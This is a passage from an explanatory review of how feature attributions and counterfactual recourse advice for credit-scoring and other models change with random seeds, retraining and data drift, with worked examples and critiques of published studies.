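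The theorem covers models with identical decisions. It doesn't extend to models with identical scores, which would have identical gradients too. It also doesn't apply to every explanation method. SHAP, for example, would give income most of the credit under the second lender's model, because learning which side of the cutoff an applicant is on usually moves the expected score more than learning her credit history does.

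To measure how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. On German Credit, a small set of loan records, two networks that differed only in their seed had an average of 1.35 of their five most important inputs in common for the same applicant. When one network was used to explain two randomly chosen applicants, their top fives had an average of 1.0 input in common. By this measure, changing the seed altered an explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. Leaving a single record out of the training data replaced about half of the top five. Explanations were more consistent on a larger set of Taiwanese credit-card records, where two networks shared 3.8 of the top five inputs for the same applicant, compared with 2.75 for two different applicants explained by one network.

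One remedy is a selective ensemble. The lender trains several networks with different seeds and has them vote on each applicant. The ensemble abstains if a statistical test shows that tossing a fair coin could easily have produced the same margin. At the usual 5% threshold, ten networks must split at least 9 to 1 for the ensemble to make a prediction. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, because even a unanimous vote among five networks would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

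When each ensemble had ten or more networks, no two ensembles gave opposite answers on any test case. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on less than 4% of cases in each of the other datasets. Averaging the members' attributions also made the explanations more consistent. A lender could refer the applicants on whom the ensemble abstained to a loan officer, but it would have to train and run 20 networks instead of one. Voting does not prevent mistakes that nearly all the networks make.

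### The attribution impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no method can remove the problem completely. It considers rankings of a model's inputs by overall importance, such as the average size of each input's SHAP values. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure might return, and complete if it ranks every pair of inputs without ties.

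The only premise is a condition called the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, the training procedure can return one model that gives the first input more credit and another that gives the second more credit. The models trained with seeds A and B are an example.

Now suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two incomes first, say payslip income. Because it is stable, it must do so for every version. But the version from seed B gives more credit to tax-return income, so a faithful ranking must put tax-return income first for that version, which is a contradiction. Putting tax-return income first for every version leads to the same contradiction with seed A.

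The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof-checking program Lean. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since a single list cannot match two lists that disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often the premise holds. They show that it holds when two inputs are statistically interchangeable, because swapping them turns any model into an equally good one with the attributions swapped. Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. For their order to become unstable, they have to be both correlated and similarly important. In a set of loans from the company Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable, because age contributed about three times as much.

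Caraker and colleagues' main experiment used measurements of breast tumours, with 30 inputs that form 435 pairs. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They called a pair unstable if two models ranked its two inputs in opposite orders more than 10% of the time. When all the models used the same training and test data, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. When the split between training and test data also changed with each seed, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. They attribute the increase to the changing test set, but a new split also changes the training records, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

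XGBoost is prone to this because it builds trees one after another. If an early tree uses one of two correlated inputs, it removes most of the signal they share, so later trees are less likely to use the other. In an idealised version of this process, the input chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. This is also the formula for the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but in simulations with trees that split only once, the ratio was only about 2.

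Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values. Interchangeable inputs then get about equal values, and the lender reports a tie. The average no longer ranks inputs within a correlated group. It also describes the model in use less accurately, because the version from seed A does weight payslip income more than twice as heavily as tax-return income. Black and colleagues avoid this inaccuracy because every network in their ensemble votes, so the average describes the system that makes the decision. Averaging can also require many more than 25 models. For the two tumour measurements whose order was least stable, averages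 of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time, and the formula that Caraker and colleagues derived gives a requirement of about 120.

### Text classifiers trained 200 times

Explanations of language models depend on the seed too. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained small text classifiers with ten seeds each and found that 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

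Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested when this happens. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots, changing only the random seed. They compared models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy on texts that all of these models had labelled the same way, so any differences were between explanations of the same decision.

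Their explanation method works backwards from the network's output and divides it among the words of the text. To measure stability, they correlated each model's explanation of a text with the average explanation from the other models. Identical explanations would score 1 and random ones about 0.

The easiest task was to separate sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". Stability was close to 1, and the explanations assigned almost all the importance to the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. The method can assign importance only to words that are present, and no word in the second class's sentences was the reason for their label. Credit applications can have the same problem, for example when a lender refuses someone for lacking a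 guarantor.

For a more realistic comparison, Loncour and colleagues trained models to separate astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and news articles from opinion pieces. Explanations were less stable for the press articles. They suggest this is because scientific abstracts contain more telltale words, whereas recognising an opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. That is plausible, but the press articles were also more than twice as long and in a different language, so the cause is uncertain.

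### Decisions that change with the seed

Loncour and colleagues left out texts on which the models disagreed, but a lender has to decide on every applicant, and some will get a different decision when only the seed changes. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. They define backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

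They repeatedly trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same 6,000 records with different seeds. Average accuracy was 70.5%, but the second model kept only 94.5% of the first one's correct answers. In a test set of 1,973 people, that means about 77 new mistakes, offset by about as many corrections. A report that gave only the overall accuracy would show no change. (Srivastava and colleagues also report that about 22% of the second model's errors were new, although their other two figures imply about 13%.)

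These were logistic regressions, which normally have a single best fit for a given set of records. The differences probably arose because training stopped before reaching that fit, as in the example with two incomes. Many of the affected people were borderline cases, but in some cases one of the models had given a probability close to 0 or 1. Developers can reduce such changes by adding a penalty during retraining for errors on cases the old version got right.

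### Faulty explanations or different models

Madhyastha and Jain regard unstable explanations as a defect because they think the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. Black and colleagues suspect that the networks have learned different rationales for the same decisions. A better explanation method would remove the instability if the current method is at fault, but would only describe the differences more accurately if the models really do differ.

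The amount of instability found depends on the explanation method. On the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found 41% of pairs unstable with SHAP but 91% with permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. To check how much of the instability was random error in SHAP, they explained a single neural network 20 times with different random samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 networks with different seeds, so random error explains little of the difference between the networks. But repeating the calculation cannot reveal an error that a method makes every time. In the example of the two lenders, the gradient would point to credit history on every run, even though credit history does not settle the decision.

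Better evidence that the models differ comes from tests that don't use attributions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions were about equally accurate. The researchers then used them to compare sentences about a man or a woman with sentences about someone in a given profession. The correlation between a version's similarity judgments and the real proportion of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

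Equally accurate models can behave differently, but that doesn't prove that any particular attribution describes the difference correctly. Apicella and colleagues similarly treat disagreement between attributions as evidence of different reasoning, but not as proof. The lender could test the attributions by lowering an applicant's payslip income by 1 without changing her tax return. Her score falls by 1.39 under seed A and by 0.61 under seed B, exactly as the attributions imply. In this example, the explanations are unstable because the models are different.

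If two inputs always change together, as monthly and annual salary do, the way an explanation divides importance between them makes no difference to anyone's decision. Naming one as the main reason would be arbitrary, so reporting "income" as a single reason would make more sense. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting correlated inputs as a group.

How much instability matters also depends on the question. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should worry if the answer changes with the seed, and an average over many models is more useful to her than a single model. A refused applicant wants to know why this model refused her. Even a faithful answer may not satisfy her, because an equally good model could have refused her for a different reason or approved her. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes even a perfectly faithful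 explanation as an account of "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". It proposes fixing a list of concepts before training and making every version produce its output through them. Explanations of different versions would then use the same terms, although the versions could still weight the concepts differently.

Apicella and colleagues recommend training several models, reporting both the average of their attributions and how much they vary, and treating cases on which good models disagree as uncertain. An operator that retrains on new data also needs to measure this variation, because some of the change in its explanations would have happened if it had retrained on the old data with a new random seed.

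## How far feature attributions move after retraining on new data

Meyer and colleagues started the old and new versions of each network from the same random weights to reduce the influence of the random seed when studying the effect of new data. They also derived a limit on how far explanations can move by combining a limit on how far new data can shift a model's weights with a limit on how much that shift can change the model's gradients.

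### From new data to new weights

The limit on the weights is

weight shift ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

The weight shift is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. The distance between the two datasets, d, is the average distance between paired records when each old record is paired with a new one so that the pairs are as close as possible. (The paper's formal definition adds the distances up, but its proof uses the average.) L, a Lipschitz constant, is the most that the old model's error can change per unit of change in a record. γ is the strength of weight decay, which keeps the weights small by adding γ times the sum of the squared weights to the error during training.

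Suppose L and d are both 0.2. The old weights then have a loss (error plus penalty) at most L × d = 0.04 higher on the new data than on the old data. The new weights minimize the loss on the new data, and weight decay guarantees that this loss rises by at least γ times the squared distance from them. The old weights are at most 0.04 above the minimum, so if γ is 0.01, they can be at most √(0.04 / 0.01) = 2 units from the new weights. Quadrupling γ would halve that limit.

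This calculation assumes that the lowest achievable loss is the same on both datasets. C corrects for any difference and equals the square root of the ratio of that difference to γ. C can be large relative to the change in the weights, although Meyer and colleagues expect it to be small. At γ = 0.001, a difference of only 0.001 in the lowest loss makes C equal to 1, and in one of their experiments at that setting the weights moved by 1.53 in total.

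The proof also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the new weights and that each dataset has a single best set of weights. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since rearranging the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the scores. The argument therefore suits fine-tuning, which probably ends near the old weights, better than training from scratch. In addition, d as defined compares only inputs, so it would be zero under pure concept drift, where the same applicants start to default more often, although the weights might move a long way. The limit holds in that case only if d also counts changes in outcomes.

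### From new weights to new gradients

In a linear model the gradients are the weights, so both move by the same amount. When the toy lender's weights went from (2, 1) to (1, 2), both moved by √2. In a neural network, the average gradient shift is at most the weight shift multiplied by the average rate at which gradients change with the weights.

Meyer and colleagues derived an upper bound on this rate for a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. The bound is ‖θ‖ + β × φ, where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and φ is a related measure that multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output. β describes how sharply the activation function, the fixed function inside each neuron, can bend. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Its graph therefore has a corner at zero, which makes β infinite, so the formula gives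 no limit. Softplus, an alternative, rounds off the corner, and a smaller β makes the curve gentler.

A developer who wants stable gradients can therefore try heavier weight decay and a smoother activation function. Meyer and colleagues offer their formulas for this kind of guidance and say they are not numerically tight. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates them may still have stable gradients.

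### Retraining on slightly different data

Meyer and colleagues tested networks on three datasets. HELOC contains 9,871 credit applications with 23 inputs, and Adult contains 32,561 people's records with six inputs for predicting income. For these two, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training records and retrained from scratch. They compared each original network with ten retrained ones and repeated this ten times. The third dataset, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 18 inputs for predicting whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. For this dataset, they trained the original network on data from before 2012 and the new one on data from all years.

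The researchers explained each network with plain gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many copies of a case, each with random noise added. For each test case, they compared the five inputs with the largest attributions before and after retraining.

| Method | Share of top five kept with the same sign, HELOC | All five kept with the same signs, HELOC | Same, WHO | Same, Adult |
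|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 55% | 1% | 3% | 38% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% | 6% | 84% |
| Kernel SHAP | 70% | 9% | 5% | 32% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 90% | 94% |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed the change in attributions. The 1% for plain gradients overstates that change, because a single changed input is enough to fail the test. On average, 55% of the top five inputs stayed in the top five with the same sign. Two lists of five drawn at random from 23 inputs would share 22% on average, even ignoring the signs. The high figures for Adult are weaker evidence of stability, because there are only six ways to choose five of its six inputs.

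Some of the instability of LIME and Kernel SHAP comes from their own random sampling, and Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's mostly to the number of samples. Random noise also imitates real drift poorly, because a recession lowers many applicants' incomes together, whereas noise changes each record independently. The WHO data contain a real change over time, but the new training set still included all the old records. The HELOC result shows that a small change in the data can reorder plain gradients, but it is not an estimate of how often a particular lender's explanations would change.

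### Training choices that make attributions more stable

The WHO experiments also allow a check on the theory. Each row of the table below describes networks that Meyer and colleagues retrained from scratch. The softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001.

| Network | Weight shift | Gradient shift | Same leading inputs and signs, plain gradients | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
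| ReLU, no weight decay | 3.97 | 0.295 | 19% | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 18% | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 30% | 92.5% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 29% | 93.2% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 39% | 92.6% |

The changes go in the predicted direction, but their sizes don't match the formula. All else equal, raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 should cut the limit on the weight shift by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), but the measured shift fell by a factor of 2. With no weight decay, the limit is infinite, yet the weights moved only slightly further than they did at 0.001.

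The gradient shift overstates the benefit of heavy weight decay. Between the second and third rows, the gradient shift fell 50-fold, but the share of cases with the same leading inputs and signs rose only from 18% to 30%. Heavy weight decay probably shrinks the gradients, which reduces the distance between them without keeping the inputs in the same order. Softplus with β = 5, a smoother activation function, reduced the gradient shift much less but kept the leading inputs in 39% of cases. For a lender that reports the main reasons for a refusal, the order matters more than the distance, so softplus was the better choice here, although it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

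Meyer and colleagues also advise operators to fine-tune where possible instead of training from scratch. At a weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning moved the weights by 1.53, compared with 3.50 for training from scratch. The difference in gradient shifts was much smaller, at 0.122 for fine-tuning and 0.150 for training from scratch. At a weight decay of 0.01, the gradients moved more with fine-tuning (0.010) than with training from scratch (0.003). The fine-tuned networks had also started from versions trained for 4,000 passes through the data instead of 80, so the differences may not be due to fine-tuning alone. The evidence for fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence for smoother activation functions.

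In further tests on HELOC, gradients were more stable with smaller training steps, larger batches of records and fewer passes through the data. Part of this benefit probably depends on the shared starting weights, because two networks that have barely moved from the same starting point will resemble each other. An operator who draws new random weights for each version loses that part of the benefit.

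Among tree-based models, random forests, which average many decision trees, generally had more stable explanations than single trees. A stronger penalty on model complexity (regularisation) made SHAP explanations of XGBoost models more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME explanations. The theory does not cover tree-based models, because trees have no useful gradients.

### Whether a smoothed explanation is faithful

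SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method, but Meyer and colleagues did not test its fidelity. In the earlier example, an applicant earns $90,000 and has an income gradient of zero because the lender's model gives no extra points above $80,000. If each $10,000 of income below that cap adds 2 points and SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of $20,000, about 31% of the noisy copies fall below the cap, and her smoothed gradient is 0.62 points per $10,000. If the retrained model raises the cap to $95,000, her plain gradient rises from 0 to 2, while the smoothed one rises only from 0.62 to 1.20.

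The smoothed explanation is more stable, but it understates a real change in the rule. A $5,000 raise would have added nothing to her score under the old version and adds a point under the new one. But under the old version, the plain gradient did not show income's contribution to her score at all. Which explanation is more faithful depends on whether she wants to know the effect of a small raise or how income matters for people roughly like her.

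Smoothing can also reduce fidelity without improving consistency. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) reports this for a cubic function. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 3 everywhere. The slope goes from 3 to 6 at x = 1 and from 12 to 15 at x = 2. The two explanations still differ by 9, but both are now wrong by 3.

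A moderate amount of smoothing sometimes helps. In tests on handwritten digits, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) found that wider smoothing made explanations steadily less sensitive to small changes in the image, while their infidelity, a measure of error, fell at first and then rose. Both results concern different inputs to one model. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) is closer to retraining because it examines stability under randomness in training. It describes a trade-off in which smoothing affects that stability but can move the explanation further from the original gradient.

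Some of the detail that smoothing removes may reflect how the model works. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A jagged explanation of such a network may be accurate. They call the distortion that smoothing introduces an "explanation gap".

In Meyer and colleagues' results on the WHO data, SmoothGrad kept the same leading inputs and signs in 91% or 92% of cases for every network in the table above, while plain gradients ranged from 18% to 39%. Smoothing may have revealed a pattern that all the networks shared, or it may have produced nearly the same explanation for every country. In the second case, stability would be easy to achieve and not very informative. Meyer and colleagues do not report how much the smoothed explanations differed from case to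 case. Black and colleagues made that comparison for gradients, and a lender should make it for SmoothGrad before relying on it.

Which network has the most stable explanations can depend on the explanation method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared heat maps from three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes could not explain the changes. Their main measure divides the area highlighted in both heat maps by the area highlighted in either.

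| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, although both methods use gradients. A developer could choose the method that makes the product look more stable. The choice of network still mattered, since ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods. The fine-tuning used no new data, so the experiment shows how much explanations can change when a network continues to learn the same task.

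### An old explanation of a new fraud detector

A bank may keep an explanation on file after replacing the model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured how well such an explanation describes the replacement. Ozechi sorted 590,540 card transactions by date, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60%, and divided the rest into four equal periods.

The detector was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual transactions without using fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the transactions at random and flags those that end up alone after few splits. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through these splits and credits the input used at each one. An input gets more credit when its split leaves the transaction in a smaller group.

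Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution in each later period. Two statistical tests detected no change in the relation between inputs and fraud, so the study appears to concern data drift.

To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from the training period and measured how far the detector's score moved. A large movement means those inputs affect the score. For detectors retrained with data from the later periods, replacing the top five inputs from a fresh explanation moved the score by about 4%, and replacing the top five from the original detector's explanation moved it by about 3%. Across the four periods, the original explanation's inputs had 75%, 72%, 77% and 72% of the effect of the fresh explanation's inputs, and 14 to 16 times the effect of five random inputs.

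Old explanations were therefore less accurate than fresh ones but still useful, and the gap did not widen with time. Ozechi concludes that operators who need accurate explanations should generate new ones after every update. This is sensible, but the new data may not have caused the gap. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also differ. If this randomness caused most of the loss of accuracy, the gap would stay roughly constant, as Ozechi found. Retraining on the original data with a new seed would have separated the two causes, but Ozechi reports no such control.

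The paper also describes the retraining inconsistently. Its methods section describes forests each trained on one later period, while its results section describes forests trained on all the data up to that period. If the second description is right and those data include the original training set, 60% of even the last forest's training transactions were also used to train the first. That would have limited how much the explanations could change.

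Even in fresh explanations, the forest's top five inputs received only about 17% of the total importance, which helps explain why replacing them moved the score by only 4%. The explanations also lost some accuracy when Ozechi left the original detector unchanged. The effect of that detector's own top five inputs fell by 9% between the first and last periods. It also became worse at detecting fraud, so ordinary monitoring would have given some warning. The study covers one dataset, one detector and one explanation method, and a credit model trained on known outcomes could behave quite differently.

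### Texts from a later period

Changes in language can affect explanations of a text classifier in the same way, even if nobody updates the classifier. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for six tasks using BERT, a small language model by current standards. They then applied eight attribution methods to texts from the training period and two later periods. They computed every explanation afresh, so they were testing whether the methods still worked on later texts.

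One of the study's tests deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and compares the fall in the classifier's confidence with the fall from deleting random words. The best method overall was scaled attention, which combines the network's attention weights (how much it draws on each word) with their gradients. On a misinformation-detection task, deleting its top words had 2.85 times the effect of deleting random words in the training period, but only 0.99 and 1.06 times the effect in the two later periods, so the explanation did about as well as a random choice. None of the other seven methods did much better. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, barely changed in the first of the later periods and rose slightly in the second, from 71.1 to 73.5.

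The opposite happened on a news topic classification task, where F1 fell from 89.1 to 85.5 while the ratio for scaled attention rose from 2.95 to 3.08. An operator cannot infer from accuracy alone whether explanations have improved or worsened.

Another test makes the misinformation result less alarming. Zhao and colleagues trained a second classifier that was given only the 20% of words ranked highest by scaled attention, and it reproduced nearly all of the first classifier's predictions in every period. Both results can be true if the later texts repeat their clues, because the highest-ranked words might be enough to produce a prediction while the remaining words produce the same one without them. The explanations also shifted over time from words such as "web" and "site" towards words such as "video" and "post", which fits a change in how misinformation spreads.

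### Networks that learn in stages

Continual learning means training a network on a sequence of datasets while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. In *Drifting explanations in continual learning* (2024), Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues tested explanations in a severe version of this, where each stage introduces new categories. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, adding two digits at each of five stages, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on all ten digits at once.

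After simple fine-tuning with no old examples, the network had 20% accuracy on the ten digits, compared with 97% for the network trained on everything. Its explanations failed in a similar way. When attributions were calculated for each possible answer to an image from the first stage, the largest ones supported 8 and 9, the last digits the network had learned, and the correct digit received little support.

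Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples from earlier stages into the new training data. A standard form of replay raised accuracy to 85% and brought the explanations closer to those of the network trained on everything. Cossu and colleagues average each network's attributions over small patches of the image and measure the difference between the two networks' averages. With the attribution method DeepLIFT, replay reduced this difference from 0.17 to 0.08 for one of the first two digits and from 0.24 to 0.10 for the other.

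Replay did not always restore the explanations when it restored accuracy. On recordings of spoken words, it raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, from 18% to 90%. But the distance between its SHAP explanations and those of the reference network stayed at 0.52 for one word and fell only from 0.52 to 0.47 for the other. An echo state network, which keeps most of its weights fixed at random values, reached 94% accuracy with distances of 0.08 and 0.15, probably partly because fixed weights cannot drift. Two networks trained on all the data with different seeds would presumably show some of this distance too.

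### Which updates do the most damage

Fine-tuning only on new kinds of cases did the most damage in these experiments, because the network lost its old abilities and the explanations of the old cases stopped making sense. This result can be reconciled with Meyer and colleagues' advice to fine-tune, because their fine-tuning data were either all the old WHO records plus newer ones or the original records with some noise. Cossu and colleagues' network saw none of the old categories again. The contents of the new training data therefore seem to matter more than whether training starts from the old weights. A lender that fine-tunes on a new type of loan should keep examples of its existing loans in the training data.

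That kind of damage is easy to detect because accuracy on old cases collapses, but changes that leave accuracy intact are easier to miss. The largest of these in Meyer and colleagues' tests occurred when they retrained ReLU networks from scratch and explained them with plain gradients. A smoother activation function or heavier weight decay would reduce the problem, though weight decay reduces changes in the gradients' size more than changes in their order. SmoothGrad would make the reported reasons even more consistent, but the lender would have to check that they are correct.

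None of these studies isolates the effect of concept drift on a retrained scoring model. An old explanation should be most misleading after such drift, because the new version has to follow a different rule to be accurate. Stable attributions would then be a warning sign, since the explanation method might have failed to detect the change.

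## When advice to a refused applicant stops working

An outdated attribution misinforms its readers, but outdated advice can also make a refused applicant waste months and money following it. Retraining is especially likely to invalidate advice because of how programs usually select it.

### How a program chooses the advice

Most methods for generating recourse build on the one that Wachter and colleagues proposed. As Ferrario and Loi write it, a program looks for the point c that minimises

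L(h(c), y) + d(x, c)

where x is the applicant's current data, h is the model and y is the outcome she wants. L is small when the model's output for c is close to that outcome, and d is the distance between c and her current data. Distance stands in for effort, so researchers call it the cost of the advice. The program can follow the model's gradients, changing the inputs a little at a time until the model approves.

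The formula allows impossible advice, such as getting younger or earning a master's degree without getting older. Later methods restrict the search to inputs people can change, to values that occur in real data, or to changes that fit known causes and effects.

These methods still look for the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, so their advice tends to place the applicant on the boundary between refusal and approval, or just past it. In the loan example, the advice to earn $45,000 gave a score exactly equal to the pass mark. Ordinary applicants are spread widely on both sides of the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary changes the decision for few of them. The same shift can invalidate most of the advice, because the advice is concentrated next to the boundary.

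### Cheap advice and lasting advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice stops working after a model is retrained. They trained a model on one set of records and generated advice for everyone it refused. They then trained a new model of the same type, with the same settings, on a second set of records, and counted how many of those people it would refuse even if they had followed the advice exactly.

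They also argue that advice requiring a smaller change is less likely to last. The distance an applicant must move consists of the distance to the boundary and a margin beyond it. If small and large recommended changes have the same distance to the boundary on average, the large ones have larger margins, and a boundary that moves at random is less likely to overtake them. The argument fails when a larger change doesn't increase the margin. In the loan example, raising the history rating by a whole point is twice the distance of raising income by half a point, but both changes end exactly at the pass mark.

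For a linear model, Rawal and colleagues derive the share of advice that fails. They assume that the search moves straight across the boundary and that, once past it, has a constant chance ρ of stopping per unit of distance. The margins then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ. If the new boundary is parallel to the old one and stricter by a distance δ, advice fails when its margin is smaller than δ. The share that fails is

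∫₀<sup>δ</sup> ρe<sup>−ρl</sup> dl = 1 − e<sup>−ρδ</sup>

where l is the margin. With ρ = 2, the average margin is 0.5. A shift of 0.1 invalidates 18% of the advice, and a shift of 0.5 invalidates 63%. More than half fails in the second case because an exponential distribution has many small margins and a few large ones. To keep failures below 5% at that shift, the average margin would have to be almost 10. Adding a fixed 0.5 to everyone's advice would prevent all the failures for much less effort.

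The formula describes only shifts against applicants, since a more lenient boundary invalidates no advice. It also depends on the search program overshooting the boundary. If the program found the exact nearest point, the slightest adverse shift would invalidate all its advice. The least realistic assumption is probably that the boundary shifts in parallel. When the toy lender's two weights swapped, the boundary rotated, which helped applicants with long credit histories and hurt those with high incomes. Rawal and colleagues argue that the formula gives a minimum for nonlinear models, but their argument also requires the boundary to move against applicants by the same distance everywhere.

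### How much advice failed in tests

Rawal and colleagues applied their test to three pairs of datasets: bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, students' results from Jordan and Kuwait, and the German Credit data before and after researchers corrected errors in it. The table shows what share of the nearest-point method's advice the new model rejected.

| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, corrected |
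|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

A model's accuracy did not indicate whether its advice would fail. The logistic regression for bail became slightly more accurate (from 94% to 95.4%) while nearly all its advice failed. If the formula applied to this model, the boundary would have moved about four times the average margin. Both neural networks for bail were about 99% accurate, but 91% of the advice from one failed, while almost none of the advice from the other did.

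Other ways of choosing advice were no more reliable. For the support vector machine, a method that used only values found in the data reduced the share of advice that failed from 100% to 3% on the bail data, but increased it from 0% to 100% on German Credit. With a method based on cause and effect, 96% of the advice failed when the random forest for German Credit changed.

The student figures come from moving a model to another country, which is a harsher test than routine retraining, and they rest on fewer than 130 students per country. The bail comparison is closer to an ordinary update. In simulations, Rawal and colleagues found that advice could fail even when only the inputs shifted and the true rule stayed the same. Both models were over 99% accurate, but the advice was concentrated where small differences between them mattered.

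Some advice would have failed even without new data. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, retrained neural networks on HELOC, the credit-application dataset also used in the attribution studies. Changing only the random seed invalidated about 25% of the advice from Growing Spheres, a program that searches for the nearest approved point. Rawal and colleagues did not measure how much of the advice they tested would have failed from a change of seed alone.

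### Preparing for the worst version

One way to make advice last is to require it to work under many possible future models. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) does this with a method called ROAR. It repeatedly finds the small change to the model's weights that would most harm the current advice, then adjusts the advice to work better under those weights while limiting how much the applicant must change. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem because it minimises the damage in the worst case.

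Under a strict version of the rule, the required income rises with the size of the weight changes the advice must withstand. Suppose each of the toy loan model's weights, 2 for income and 1 for history, could change by up to 0.1. In the worst case they fall to 1.9 and 0.9, and the refused applicant needs an income of about $49,000 instead of $45,000. When the lender retrained the model, each weight changed by 1. To be safe against every change of that size, the program would have to assume weights of 1 and 0, and she would need $120,000, although the retrained model required only $60,000.

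Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with the nearest-point method on three kinds of change. They measured how much an applicant had to change by adding up the changes to the applicant's inputs, with numerical inputs in standard deviations.

| Change | Model | Nearest-point: cost | Nearest-point: still works | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | Logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
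| German Credit, corrected | Neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Small-business loans, later years | Logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Small-business loans, later years | Neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Students, second school | Logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Students, second school | Neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

ROAR's advice lasted much better in every row, but on German Credit it required about three times as much change. For the logistic regression on the small-business loans, however, ROAR's advice required less change than the nearest-point method's. The nearest-point program had evidently not found the nearest points, because a third method found valid advice that required an average change of 1.50. Some advice is therefore fragile even though it requires large changes, and a better search could improve it without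 a trade-off.

The first row is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. Rawal and colleagues found that the correction to German Credit invalidated 4% of nearest-point advice for a logistic regression, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%. The second figure varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 27 points. None of these rates is a reliable estimate for a lender's own model.

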